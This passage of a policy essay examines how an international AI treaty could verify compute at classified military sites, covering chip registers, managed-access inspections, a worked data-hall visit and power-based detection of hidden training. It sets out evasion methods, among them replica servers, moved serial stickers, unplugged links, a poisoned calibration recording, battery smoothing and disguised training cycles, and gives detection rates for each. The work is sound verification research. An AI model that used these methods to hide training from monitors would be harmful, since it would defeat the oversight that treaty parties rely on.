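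Registration without inspection would be a partial remedy. Aarne and Petrie favour a low threshold for registering chips, because a register is cheap and makes it easier to extend checks later. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a hardware inventory report that could serve as a model for the entry. The report is adapted from the itemised lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. A data centre would list its chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and submit the list confidentially to a central body. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low for now, because no such body exists. At a classified site, the list would also reveal computing capacity, one of the secrets the host wants to keep.

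Any fixed limit would gradually become less effective as training methods improve. Aarne and Petrie argue that better methods also help whoever has the most computing power, so it may be enough to govern the most advanced models and use their abilities for defence. This is a better argument for a treaty that lets the most advanced models keep improving than for the MIRI draft, which tries to stop that.

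### Lighter checks for some sites

Article VII, paragraph 5 of the draft gives two grounds for grading, likelihood of AI work and sensitivity, which should affect the checks differently. The more capacity a site has for training, the more harm a violation could do, and the more assurance the inspecting side needs. A site's sensitivity is a reason to obtain that assurance by less revealing methods. If sensitivity also lowered the standard of proof, grading would partly exempt sensitive sites, and the most capable secret sites would benefit most.

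Suppose a military has three machines. The first has only ordinary processors unsuited to AI, so confirming its inventory and occasionally inspecting it for new chips might be enough. The second has 1,000 AI chips, but slow links between small groups of them make large training runs impractical, so inspectors would mainly have to confirm that the links stayed slow. The third has 10,000 AI chips with fast links. It could reach the treaty's limit on training in 28 hours, so it would need continuous monitoring however secret its work was.

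The host would still declare each machine's location and chips to the treaty body, but could say much less about what the machine is used for. Aarne and Petrie describe military data centres that have no outside network connection and release only a minimal, verifiable statement of compliance. A laboratory with dangerous biological data could prove that it was doing conventional analysis and not training a powerful model. Both cases depend on a proposed tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip, and the rival state would have to trust that processor.

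A cheater's best move would be to get a capable site into a lenient grade, perhaps by calling a commercial data centre military or by installing faster links after the site is classified. An AI treaty could therefore hardly copy the US safeguards agreement, which lets the host decide which sites get special treatment. The inspecting side could instead have a say in each classification, and the treaty could limit the total capacity in the most lenient grade. Any change of chips or links would require a new assessment.

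### Equal checks and shutdown

Equal checks would hold a classified site to the same rules as a commercial one. Under the draft, the host would hand over its chip register, declare what the chips were running, and accept whatever mix of checks the Coalition Technical Body applied elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these checks to be technically sufficient to stop violations at monitored facilities, so a cheater would do better to hide chips elsewhere. But Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out sovereignty, which is the main reason a military would refuse. Equal treatment could also weaken the treaty if governments insisted on lighter checks everywhere to protect their secret sites.

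A site that refused checks could lose its AI chips or have to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. The host would declare which chips were switched off or being removed, without revealing what they had been used for. The draft requires a host removing chips to give the Technical Body 14 days' notice, get its approval, and let inspectors watch the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the Body certifies their destruction, so a host could not write off working chips by calling them broken.

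Chips that are switched off but intact still leave the host with a short breakout time. If it expelled the inspectors and restarted 1,000 chips, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. Moving the chips to a monitored site in the same country has a similar weakness, since the host could seize them back. Destroying them would remove that risk but also end every permitted use. The draft gives the United States and China a veto over the Technical Body's decisions, so either could apparently block a shutdown order against its own site.

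### Separating AI chips from secret work

A host could avoid part of the conflict between inspection and secrecy by keeping AI chips out of sensitive compounds and putting them in a less secret data centre. Military staff would use the machines over an encrypted link, as a company uses a cloud service. Inspectors could then do their work without learning unrelated secrets, such as the layout of a command centre or weapons laboratory. The data on the AI machines could still be classified, though, and traffic on the link could show when the compound was busy.

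Housing AI and non-AI machines in different buildings is a more modest form of separation. Scher and colleagues compare it with the START I nuclear treaty of 1991, which barred states from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch facilities, where inspectors might confuse the two kinds of rocket. Their draft includes separate housing only as an aim. In the commentary, they concede that operators often house the machines together and that separating them might be more inconvenient than monitoring a mixed site. Systems with combined processors, such as El Capitan, could not be separated this way without new hardware.

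Separation also has a military disadvantage. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in consolidating chips in a few known places, because other states can more easily watch them and, if necessary, strike them. A general would see this as a reason to keep the chips dispersed or behind a base's defences.

American policy also encourages building AI data centres on military land. An executive order of July 2025 told the Defense Department to identify sites on military bases that it could lease for data centres, and that October the Air Force invited companies to propose projects at five bases. A commercial data centre on a base might do no secret work, but inspectors would have to cross the base to reach it, and the host could cite the base's security to delay them. A treaty could reduce this problem by grading each data centre on the work it does, whoever owns the land, and by requiring new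 ones to have a separate entrance and power supply. Scher and colleagues mention that other agreements might treat all AI data centres as military facilities, in which case military status could no longer justify lighter terms.

### Permitted training on classified data

The draft's rules are most awkward for training that is legal but large enough to report, because the host must give the Technical Body's staff access to all its code and data. The staff can review both on site, and inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. If the Body considers the access insufficient, it can refuse permission.

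Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent for review on the premises. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises, as long as the information remains available for further examination. This protects documents from theft in transit, but an inspector could still remember an agent's name or a detail of a warhead.

The finished model could also leak secrets. The draft entitles the Technical Body to copies of the model during and after training, so a host that protected its data could still reveal traces of it by handing over the parameters.

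The size limit does not depend on the content of the training data. For ordinary training on text, inspectors could estimate the computation from the size of the model and the number of training tokens. A host might show its code and prove both numbers while keeping the text sealed. But inspectors could then no longer check for prohibited data methods, which the draft covers along with other training techniques. For example, they would not see that a cheater had trained a model on answers from a more capable secret model, which can pass on some of that model's abilities with much less computation.

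Military laboratories could avoid the problem for now by keeping runs small, as Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have done with their prototype. But intelligence agencies may have far more data, and reinforcement learning could use much more computation on the same data. An agency could also train on unclassified data under full inspection and let the finished model look up secret documents when needed. As a fallback, the draft allows the Technical Body to make exceptions for activities it considers safe, including a presumption of approval for reportable runs. The listed examples are civilian, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and a rival would have little reason to extend the exceptions to an intelligence agency's secret model.

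### The fairness objection

Scher and colleagues concede that having different rules for different sites could make the agreement less viable if other states thought the rules were unfair. A country with no secret AI sites would open all its data centres, while the United States and China kept inspectors at a distance from some of theirs. Those two would also have the most influence over the rules, because they would be the only initial members of the draft's governing council. Companies might also object if a competitor with military contracts faced lighter checks.

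An unequal treaty can still attract members. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members, yet it has 191 parties. The inequality caused trouble during the negotiations because industrial countries feared that safeguards would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to accept safeguards on their own civilian facilities, and West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the importance of those offers. The resulting US agreement requires the IAEA to use the same procedures at the American facilities it selects as at similar ones in states without nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and Scher and colleagues argue that even one state building superintelligence outside an AI treaty would be unacceptable.

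A better approach is to hold every site to the same standard of proof and vary only the method. A military data centre could have fewer visitors and more automated monitoring, as long as a banned run was as likely to be caught there as at a commercial site. Other states could accept this without trusting the host's motives, but they would need evidence that the less intrusive checks worked equally well. The treaty would also have to offer the same terms to every member with a comparable site. For the United States and China, equal treatment might mean that each could place the same amount of computing capacity under the less intrusive checks, although the country with more classified machines would then have to open more of them to ordinary inspection.

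## Letting inspectors into a secret site

Even a military data centre with mostly automated checks would have to admit inspectors now and then, if only to confirm that the chips on the register exist. Arms control has a procedure for such visits, called managed access, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host may hide secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it still has to answer the question that prompted the visit. The most detailed version is in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), whose inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

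### A challenge inspection, step by step

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW routinely inspects sites that members have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not. The procedure is in Part X of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

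A government requesting an inspection must identify the site, the treaty provisions at issue and its grounds for suspicion. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, and neither government involved may take part. The Director-General then assembles a team with no nationals of either country. The accusing government may send an observer, who can make recommendations but sees only what the host allows.

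| Hours after the team reaches the country | Latest point for each step at an undeclared site |
|---|---|
| −12 | Host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | Host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | Team reaches the perimeter and takes over watching the exits |
| 108 | Host gives access inside the perimeter |
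| 192 | Inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The accusing government draws the requested perimeter at least ten metres outside any building. The host can propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose all of that area. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's perimeter is used. Either way, the host must give access inside the requested perimeter. A wider perimeter keeps inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they wait. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts, says it also adds places to hide evidence.

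At the exits, the team logs, photographs and films departing vehicles, and may inspect them under managed access. People leaving on foot or in private cars are exempt. These rules would work fairly well for AI chips, because moving a few hundred servers takes trucks, but they would do little to stop data from leaving. A 70-billion-parameter model is about 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The host could also have deleted the model before the team landed.

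Inside the perimeter, the host must allow as much access as it can. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. Under the annex, the host can remove sensitive papers, shroud displays and equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned or controlled substances are present. In exceptional cases, it can let only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site.

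If the host keeps an object or room hidden, it must still make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the object or room has no connection with the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

The host can also ask the team to inspect only a sample of buildings or rooms, which the inspectors choose. Tucker's workshop discussed a fictional case in which the host offered access to five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If only one room held the weapons work, the draw would miss it two times out of three. Some participants thought this an inappropriate use of the method, which works best where the spaces look alike and have the same purpose, as in a row of storage bunkers. Several would have let the team walk past all the open doors before choosing. A data hall with rows of identical racks is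 more like the bunkers than the laboratory.

Hiding part of a measurement can also weaken the evidence. OPCW chemists use software that hides some of an instrument's results, with five levels of strictness. At the strictest level it reports only yes or no, so the chemist cannot tell whether a match was exact or partial, or even whether the machine is working. The workshop's alternative was to analyse samples openly in front of the host.

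The team must give the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW not to circulate unrelated secrets. The report must also assess how much access the host gave, so if the host covered half the site, the report would record it.

The timetable is much shorter for declared sites. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arrival, and at most types of declared site the briefing before access may last no more than three hours. Access could begin about 39 hours after notice, compared with 120 hours at an undeclared site. A classified data centre on an AI treaty's register would count as a declared site, so negotiators could copy the shorter timetable.

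By the May 2002 workshop, no member had requested a challenge inspection, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) observe that states still tend not to challenge a violator backed by a great power. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The practical evidence on managed access comes mostly from exercises and other treaties.

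### The nuclear version

After the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Annual inspections of Iraq's declared facilities had almost entirely missed it, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* recounts. In 1997 the IAEA's members responded with a Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which gave inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

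Under Article 7 of the protocol, a state can request managed access to protect information that would help others make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. It can tell the IAEA in advance which places may need managed access. The arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to provide credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

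Article 7 is only a few sentences long and has no list of protective methods, such as shrouding equipment, and no timetable for talks. It also omits national security as a ground for restrictions, because the model protocol was written for states that had given up nuclear weapons. The United States added its own national security exclusion. More importantly, a host meets its obligation under the CWC by making every reasonable effort, even if doubt remains, whereas under Article 7 any restrictions must still allow inspectors to obtain credible assurance. An AI treaty would do better to combine Article 7's standard with the CWC's list of methods, since a rival that still had doubts about a 10,000-chip site would hardly be satisfied by evidence that the host had made an effort.

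### How the United States came to want limits

American officials proposed much more intrusive inspections before they had to consider being inspected themselves. On 18 April 1984, Vice President George Bush presented a draft chemical weapons treaty in Geneva, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. Smithson, in *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 essay on the Chemical Weapons Convention, says its central demand was inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. The demand astonished other governments because the superpowers did not yet allow each other even routine inspections. Covington, the colonel who headed chemical weapons negotiations for the US Joint Staff, thought the slogan of inspections at any time and place went well beyond the original intent. The draft text promised unimpeded access to places that a government controlled.

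The American position changed when Moscow began to accept inspections. By August 1987, Soviet negotiators in the talks on intermediate-range missiles were demanding entry to places that Western governments wanted to keep closed. President Reagan then approved a proposal to sharply limit short-notice inspections and drop the demand for permanent inspectors at Soviet missile production, assembly and maintenance plants. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that the main reason was opposition from US intelligence agencies and European allies. The CIA, NSA, FBI and Department of Energy wanted no challenge inspections where Soviet visitors might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. A second, technical reason was that the Soviet Union had just agreed to give up these missiles worldwide, which made a hidden force harder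 to maintain and reduced the need for inspections.

The United States brought the new view to the chemical weapons talks. In 1991 it joined Britain, Japan and Australia in proposing managed access, under which negotiations could delay inspectors' entry by up to six and a half days. Covington acknowledged that the plan deliberately favoured protecting the host. France and Germany wanted more intrusive inspections, while China and the non-aligned countries were surprisingly supportive of the plan. The final treaty reduced the maximum delay to 108 hours, or four and a half days.

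This shows that a state's opening position on inspection is a poor guide to what its own agencies will accept. The agencies with the most to hide may not examine a proposal seriously until it looks likely to apply to them. Resistance also continued after ratification. Smithson describes an early OPCW inspection in the United States to which the inspectors had brought the wrong plug adapter. Their American escorts refused to lend them the right one or let them buy it, because it would not have been approved equipment.

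### What trial inspections gave away

Britain was the first to test whether a sensitive site could prove its compliance and still protect its secrets. By late 1990 it had completed six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years, a defence minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). John Walker of the Foreign Office, who later drew lessons from the inspections for Tucker's workshop, concluded that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, provided the staff prepare carefully and set limits. He also advised hosts against being too helpful, because inspectors became suspicious when they felt that their hosts were leading them.

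American trials were less reassuring. A 1994 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee describes a study by the Livermore laboratory, which found that inspectors could easily learn classified information. In one experiment, the team took samples only from outside a rocket propellant plant, yet analysis revealed classified ingredients, including the chemicals that control how fast the fuel burns.

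In another trial, at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana in September 1990, the organisers asked one team member, a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant, to spy. The engineer worked out some of the company's proprietary process by looking around and reading records for two and a half days. The government objected that a real inspector would have had other duties and closer supervision. That is fair, but a real spy would also have had better training. The Committee concluded that some loss of secrets was likely, at least through monitoring at the perimeter.

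Both leaks have equivalents at a data centre. A storage drive, or a recording of a machine's radio emissions, could reveal far more in a foreign laboratory than an inspector would notice on site, so the host would not want inspectors to take away anything that could have captured data. The engineer's success is harder to guard against, because an AI treaty would need inspectors who understand large computing clusters, and they could learn the most from the cooling, the network layout and the ratio of storage to processors.

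The Pentagon responded mainly by preparing sites for inspection. Its Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program kept a database of government facilities and more than 11,000 defence contractors, so that it could quickly warn sites and advise them on what to protect. By 1994 the agency in charge had spent nearly 5,000 working days on at least 118 exercises and mock inspections for the chemical treaty, and had also completed 35 full mock inspections. Even so, the government told the Committee that parts of certain facilities would stay closed to inspectors for national security reasons, and that it would offer other ways to address any suspicion.

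### Gates, covers and swabs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty avoided most of these problems by keeping inspectors outside the factory. For 13 years, about 30 Americans lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and watched the traffic leaving its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans were looking for the banned SS-20 missile, but the permitted SS-25 was large enough to hide an SS-20 first stage inside its casing. The American sensor at the gate therefore X-rayed two thin slices of each departing rail canister, as Smithson explains. The Americans could also occasionally have a canister opened to measure the stage inside.

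Inspectors at a similar gate could detect servers entering or leaving a data centre. But unlike a missile, a trained model can be used where it was made or sent out through a cable. Scher and colleagues cite the INF gates as a precedent, but conclude that monitoring from the perimeter would give only some clues about what the chips are doing.

START I let inspectors check up close that a missile carried no more warheads than declared. The host could cover the missile's front end to hide the design, as long as inspectors could still count the warheads. American inspectors later complained that some Russian covers made counting difficult, so it is worth agreeing on the dimensions of covers in advance.

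Iran's own staff did part of the inspectors' work at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran where the IAEA suspected that Iran might have tested explosive triggers for nuclear weapons. Parchin was not a declared nuclear facility, but SIPRI (2016), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the IAEA could request managed access under Iran's Additional Protocol. Erdbrink and Sanger (2015) reported in *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* that Iranian technicians wiped surfaces for traces of nuclear material in September 2015, while the IAEA monitored them with video cameras, still cameras and GPS tracking.

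The IAEA's own experts usually take samples like those Iran collected at Parchin, according to CBS News' *IAEA chief defends controversial Iran inspection technique*. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, vouched for the authenticity of Iran's samples. SIPRI considered sampling by the host unusual but technically sound if inspectors were physically present, which is a stricter condition than watching by camera. According to The Times of Israel's *Iran: UN nuclear watchdog did not oversee Parchin sampling*, Iran's envoy denied that there had been any outside supervision. The two sides could therefore disagree even about what procedure had been followed.

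In *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* (2015), Amano said that extensive work at the site since early 2012 had undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. He had visited the building the day before and found it empty and recently renovated. The sampling method mattered less than the three years Iran had to alter the site, and an equivalent alteration at a data centre would take minutes.

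### One visit to a classified data hall

No treaty yet has a procedure for inspecting a secret AI site. A plausible one could combine Part X with the steps that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes for checking that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. Suppose a military has declared a hall with 1,000 AI chips, in 125 eight-chip servers across 25 racks. Ten more racks hold storage and encryption equipment. The host says that the links between servers are slow, so the hall can run AI models but cannot practically train a large one.

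The treaty body gives notice and names the hall to be inspected. From that moment, the host may not move servers or change cables, and cameras record the doors. Before the team arrives, the host logs off terminals and covers anything sensitive. On arrival, the host checks the team's identities and equipment, and the team checks its escorts' identities against a list sent in advance. The host then briefs the team for up to three hours, with a floor plan, the declared rack layout and a list of what the host has covered.

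| What the host hides | How it can still answer the inspectors' question |
|---|---|
| Screens and status displays | The displays stay off, since the count does not depend on them |
| Labels with project or customer names | Tape covers the name but leaves the serial number visible |
| Storage racks | Staff lift part of the shroud to show drives, with no AI servers among them |
| Encryption units | One inspector views them from an agreed distance |
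| A locked room next door | Staff show that its power supply and cooling could not support many AI chips |

The team first walks every row and compares the number of racks and servers with the declaration. This count reveals the site's capacity, which the register has already disclosed. Scher and Thiergart suggest also comparing the site's actual power use with what the declared chips should need. For example, 125 servers that each use about 10 kilowatts under full load would draw 1.25 megawatts. If the hall drew two megawatts, the host would have to explain the difference. The test could miss extra chips that were switched off during the visit.

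Replicas can fool inspectors who only count machines. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. They allege that the group put thousands of non-working replicas in a Southeast Asian warehouse where the real machines were supposed to be (Fortune, 2026). Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, two people allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should examine stickers for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

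The team therefore inspects the inside of ten of the 125 servers, which both sides choose by rolling dice so that neither can steer the choice. Host staff disconnect each chosen server, remove its storage drives and open the case, while an inspector watches without touching anything. The inspector confirms the type and number of chips. The host then starts the server from a fresh drive containing a short test program that both sides have examined. The program makes the chips perform a known calculation and report their built-in serial numbers. The drive stays at the site afterwards, as the host's rules on classified storage require.

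Inspectors need a record to check the serial numbers against. The MIRI draft would require the host to hand over the full list, but a classified site could keep the list in a safe and give the treaty body only a commitment for each line, meaning a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the line's content without revealing it. The host then shows inspectors the lines for the ten chosen servers, and they check that those lines match both the fingerprints and the machines. The other 115 servers' numbers remain secret. Avellar and Grunewald caution that such a comparison is only as reliable as the record behind it. It would not reveal another thousand chips that the host had never listed and kept in an undeclared building.

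How many servers to open depends on how many replicas the host might have used. The chance that a random sample of n servers misses all k replicas among N servers is

P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the host had replaced 25 of the 125 servers and moved the real ones to a secret site, opening ten would expose the fraud about 90 per cent of the time. If it had replaced only five, the chance would be 35 per cent, and the team would have to open 46 servers to reach 90 per cent.

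Inspectors also have more time to catch a small theft. The 200 chips from 25 missing servers could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 58 days, but the 40 chips from five servers would need 292. If inspectors came every month and opened ten servers each time, they would have about a 98 per cent chance of catching the smaller theft within nine visits, provided the replicas stayed in place. Repeated small samples would therefore protect the host's secrets better than a single large sample and still catch most cheating.

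The last check is of the cabling, because training across many servers needs much more communication than running a model does. In ordinary training, the servers must combine their adjustments to the parameters after every step. For a 70-billion-parameter model, one set of adjustments is about 1.1 trillion bits, which takes 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take roughly 600,000 steps if each step used four million tokens, so at that speed the exchanges alone would take 21 years. With eight 400-gigabit links per server, a common arrangement in AI clusters, they would take less than three days.

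Inspectors would compare the switches and cables with the declared plan, trace a random sample of cables from end to end, and check the opened servers for fast network ports. They would also count the cables leaving the hall, though the host could hide where those cables went. Host staff could photograph any discrepancy, and the prints could stay under seal at the site.

Slow cables are a weaker barrier than the 21-year figure suggests. Researchers have developed training methods in which servers work alone for hundreds of steps between data exchanges. With one exchange every 500 steps, the waiting time would fall to about 15 days, if each server could hold the whole model. The MIRI draft restricts further research on distributed training that would evade monitoring, but the published methods would remain available. The declared plan might therefore have to limit the links to well below one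 gigabit a second, which could also slow some permitted work.

After such a visit, the inspectors could write a one-page report stating whether the count matched, how many of the ten servers passed, whether the cabling followed the plan, and what access the host had refused. The host would check the draft for secrets, as under the chemical treaty, while the inspectors' notes stayed sealed.

If all the checks passed, the other side would have good evidence of the number, type and wiring of the chips on that day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as feasible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Of the things inspected, the wiring is the easiest to change. A hall with eight fast links per server has 1,000 cables, and ten technicians taking five minutes per cable could remove them all in just over eight hours.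 A host that ignored the ban on changes could disconnect them between the notice and the team's arrival, then put them back after the team left. It could complete a banned run about 12 days later. Seals on the network ports, or cameras over the racks, would make this much riskier.

The visit would not show what the chips had been used for the week before. Training leaves no mark on the chips, and their working memory is lost when the power goes off. Inspectors could ask for the hall's records of past jobs, but the host's own staff keep those records and could have altered them. Accurate records would also reveal the projects and customers whose names the host had taped over for the visit.

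## Telling AI training from other work by outside measurements

Inspectors who visit a classified data hall can count its chips, but they need another way to learn what the chips do between visits. They could leave sensors behind. A chip's power use, heat, network traffic and number formats depend on the work it is doing, and sensors can record some of these without reading any data. Alternatively, a treaty could physically restrict the machines so that a large training run would take too long to be worth attempting.

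### How training differs from other work

Training repeats a cycle many thousands of times. Each chip runs examples through the model (the forward pass) and calculates how every parameter should change (the backward pass). The chips then pool their results and update the parameters. Because the chips work in step, the whole cluster's power use rises while they calculate and dips while they pool results, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) draws on published measurements in which the calculation takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle and power then drops by about 30 per cent.

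Inference power usually fluctuates irregularly from second to second, because requests arrive at random and the software adds and removes them at every step. Over hours and days, training draws steadier power than inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs that keep thousands of chips near full power for days to months, while inference varies with demand.

| | Large-scale training | Inference | Physical simulation | Signal processing and code-breaking |
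|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Regular cycle, about once a second | Irregular | Often regular, with one cycle per time step | Steady, or in bursts as data arrive |
| Traffic between servers | Very large exchanges among all servers | Small, frequent messages | Mostly between neighbouring parts of the problem | Often little |
| Usual number format | 16 or 8 bits | 16 bits or fewer | Mostly 64 bits | Integers, or 32 bits |

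Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a thermal sensor measures much the same thing as a power meter, only more slowly. Metal and coolant smooth out a one-second cycle in power use, so heat is more useful for confirming whether a rack is on or off.

Training produces far more network traffic than inference. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 study of verification works through an example based on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that was trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. In every 6.2-second training step, each group sent and received about 810 gigabytes of adjustments to the parameters, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. They estimate that a group of the same size doing inference would need to transfer at most 85 kilobytes of text a second, about 1.5 million times less.

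However, heavy traffic does not prove that a site is training AI. *NUNA* (2026), a study of communication between chips, notes that scientific computing has used group exchanges for decades and that AI adopted them later. Number formats are a better clue. Simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers because rounding errors build up over many time steps, while neural networks can work with much less precise arithmetic.

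### Experiments on classifying workloads

The idea began with commercial clouds. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies could recognise large training runs from data they already hold, such as billing records and basic figures on hardware use. They left open how well this would work against a customer who tried to hide a training run.

Four studies in 2026 examined that question with different sensors. Rahman and Tajdari read counters built into the chips, which report figures such as power, temperature and memory use (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200, a close relative of the H100 (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). Kimpson made longer recordings with the same type of probe (*Verifying Declared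 AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a single meter on the power supply to a whole data centre.

| Study | Hardware | Work tested | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia chip models, read once a second | 162 workloads, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false alarms | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, 10 million readings a second | 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads, 930 recordings | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
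| Kimpson | One H200, about 200,000 readings a second | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter, 20 readings a second | 200 simulated recordings of each kind | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day |

Rahman and Tajdari's results are the most relevant to a site with mixed work, because their 185 non-AI runs included 65 of scientific computing, such as simulations of bodies moving under gravity. The weakness of their method is that software on the host's machine reports the counters, so a host could replay readings from permitted work while it trained a model. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method needs tamper-resistant hardware against such a host. A probe on the power cable doesn't rely on the host's software, but inspectors would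 have to install and guard one for every chip they wanted to monitor.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that a brief dip in current during parameter updates reveals training. The dip occurs because memory speed limits this step, leaving the chip's arithmetic units mostly idle. They tried to disguise training in four ways, by splitting the update into pieces, slowing the work, mixing in decoy inference, and combining decoys with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. These disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. A classifier trained on the first three disguises detected training under the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to check for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent.

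Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of attack and defence. New disguises often worked at first, and some escaped the original classifier, but retraining restored most of its ability to detect them. The 43 to 87 per cent in the table is for unfamiliar disguises by an evader who knew how the previous classifier worked. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifiers detected at least 99.6 per cent of it. That is encouraging for a treaty, since a banned run would need many chips, but the largest machines tested had eight.

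Kimpson's method needs no examples of cheating. Inspectors record the current while a chip does its declared work, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current departs from that recording. In the main test, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

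The recording is also a weak point. If inspectors leave out a type of permitted work, they usually notice because the monitor raises constant alarms. But a host could secretly train a model during the recording. Kimpson found that 90 seconds of training in a 28-minute calibration recording cut detection of one type of hidden training from 100 per cent to zero. The monitor still recognised undisguised training, so a routine test would not have exposed the sabotage. At a commercial site, inspectors could read the code during the recording to confirm what was running, but a classified site would be very unlikely to allow that.

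A meter for the whole facility would be less intrusive. Kimpson and colleagues' detector uses a technique from gravitational-wave astronomy to follow the once-a-second cycle of training even as it speeds up or slows down. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated it. The best version of this disguise hid 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but in a small experiment it increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93 per cent. About one in eight runs disguised this way would escape detection however long the meter ran, and a host that knew how the detector worked could choose a cycle length that improved its chances of escaping.

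A data centre could also hide training by using batteries that supply extra power during each calculation and recharge during each exchange, so that the meter shows constant power use. A second meter between the batteries and the chips would reveal the cycle. The study's main limitation is that all its data came from a mathematical model, and the part representing inference has not been checked against real measurements.

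Even this meter's two 10-bit readings a second could carry up to 630 million bits a year, 7,200 times as much as the hourly readings discussed earlier. The host could accept the meter only if the meter analysed the readings on site and released nothing but the result.

### Why power cannot show how much computation happened

A treaty limit in FLOP depends on the size of a training run as well as its presence. One of the approaches in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is to add up a site's declared work and compare it with the total that sensors suggest. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that a power meter alone is poor at this, because the energy per operation varies too much. They derive an energy limit on hidden work:

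H ≤ [(e₁ − e₀) × D + E] / c

H is the number of hidden operations and D is the number of declared ones. e₁ and e₀ are the most and least energy a declared operation might use, and c is the least energy a hidden operation could use. E is the uncertainty about the energy used for idling and other overheads.

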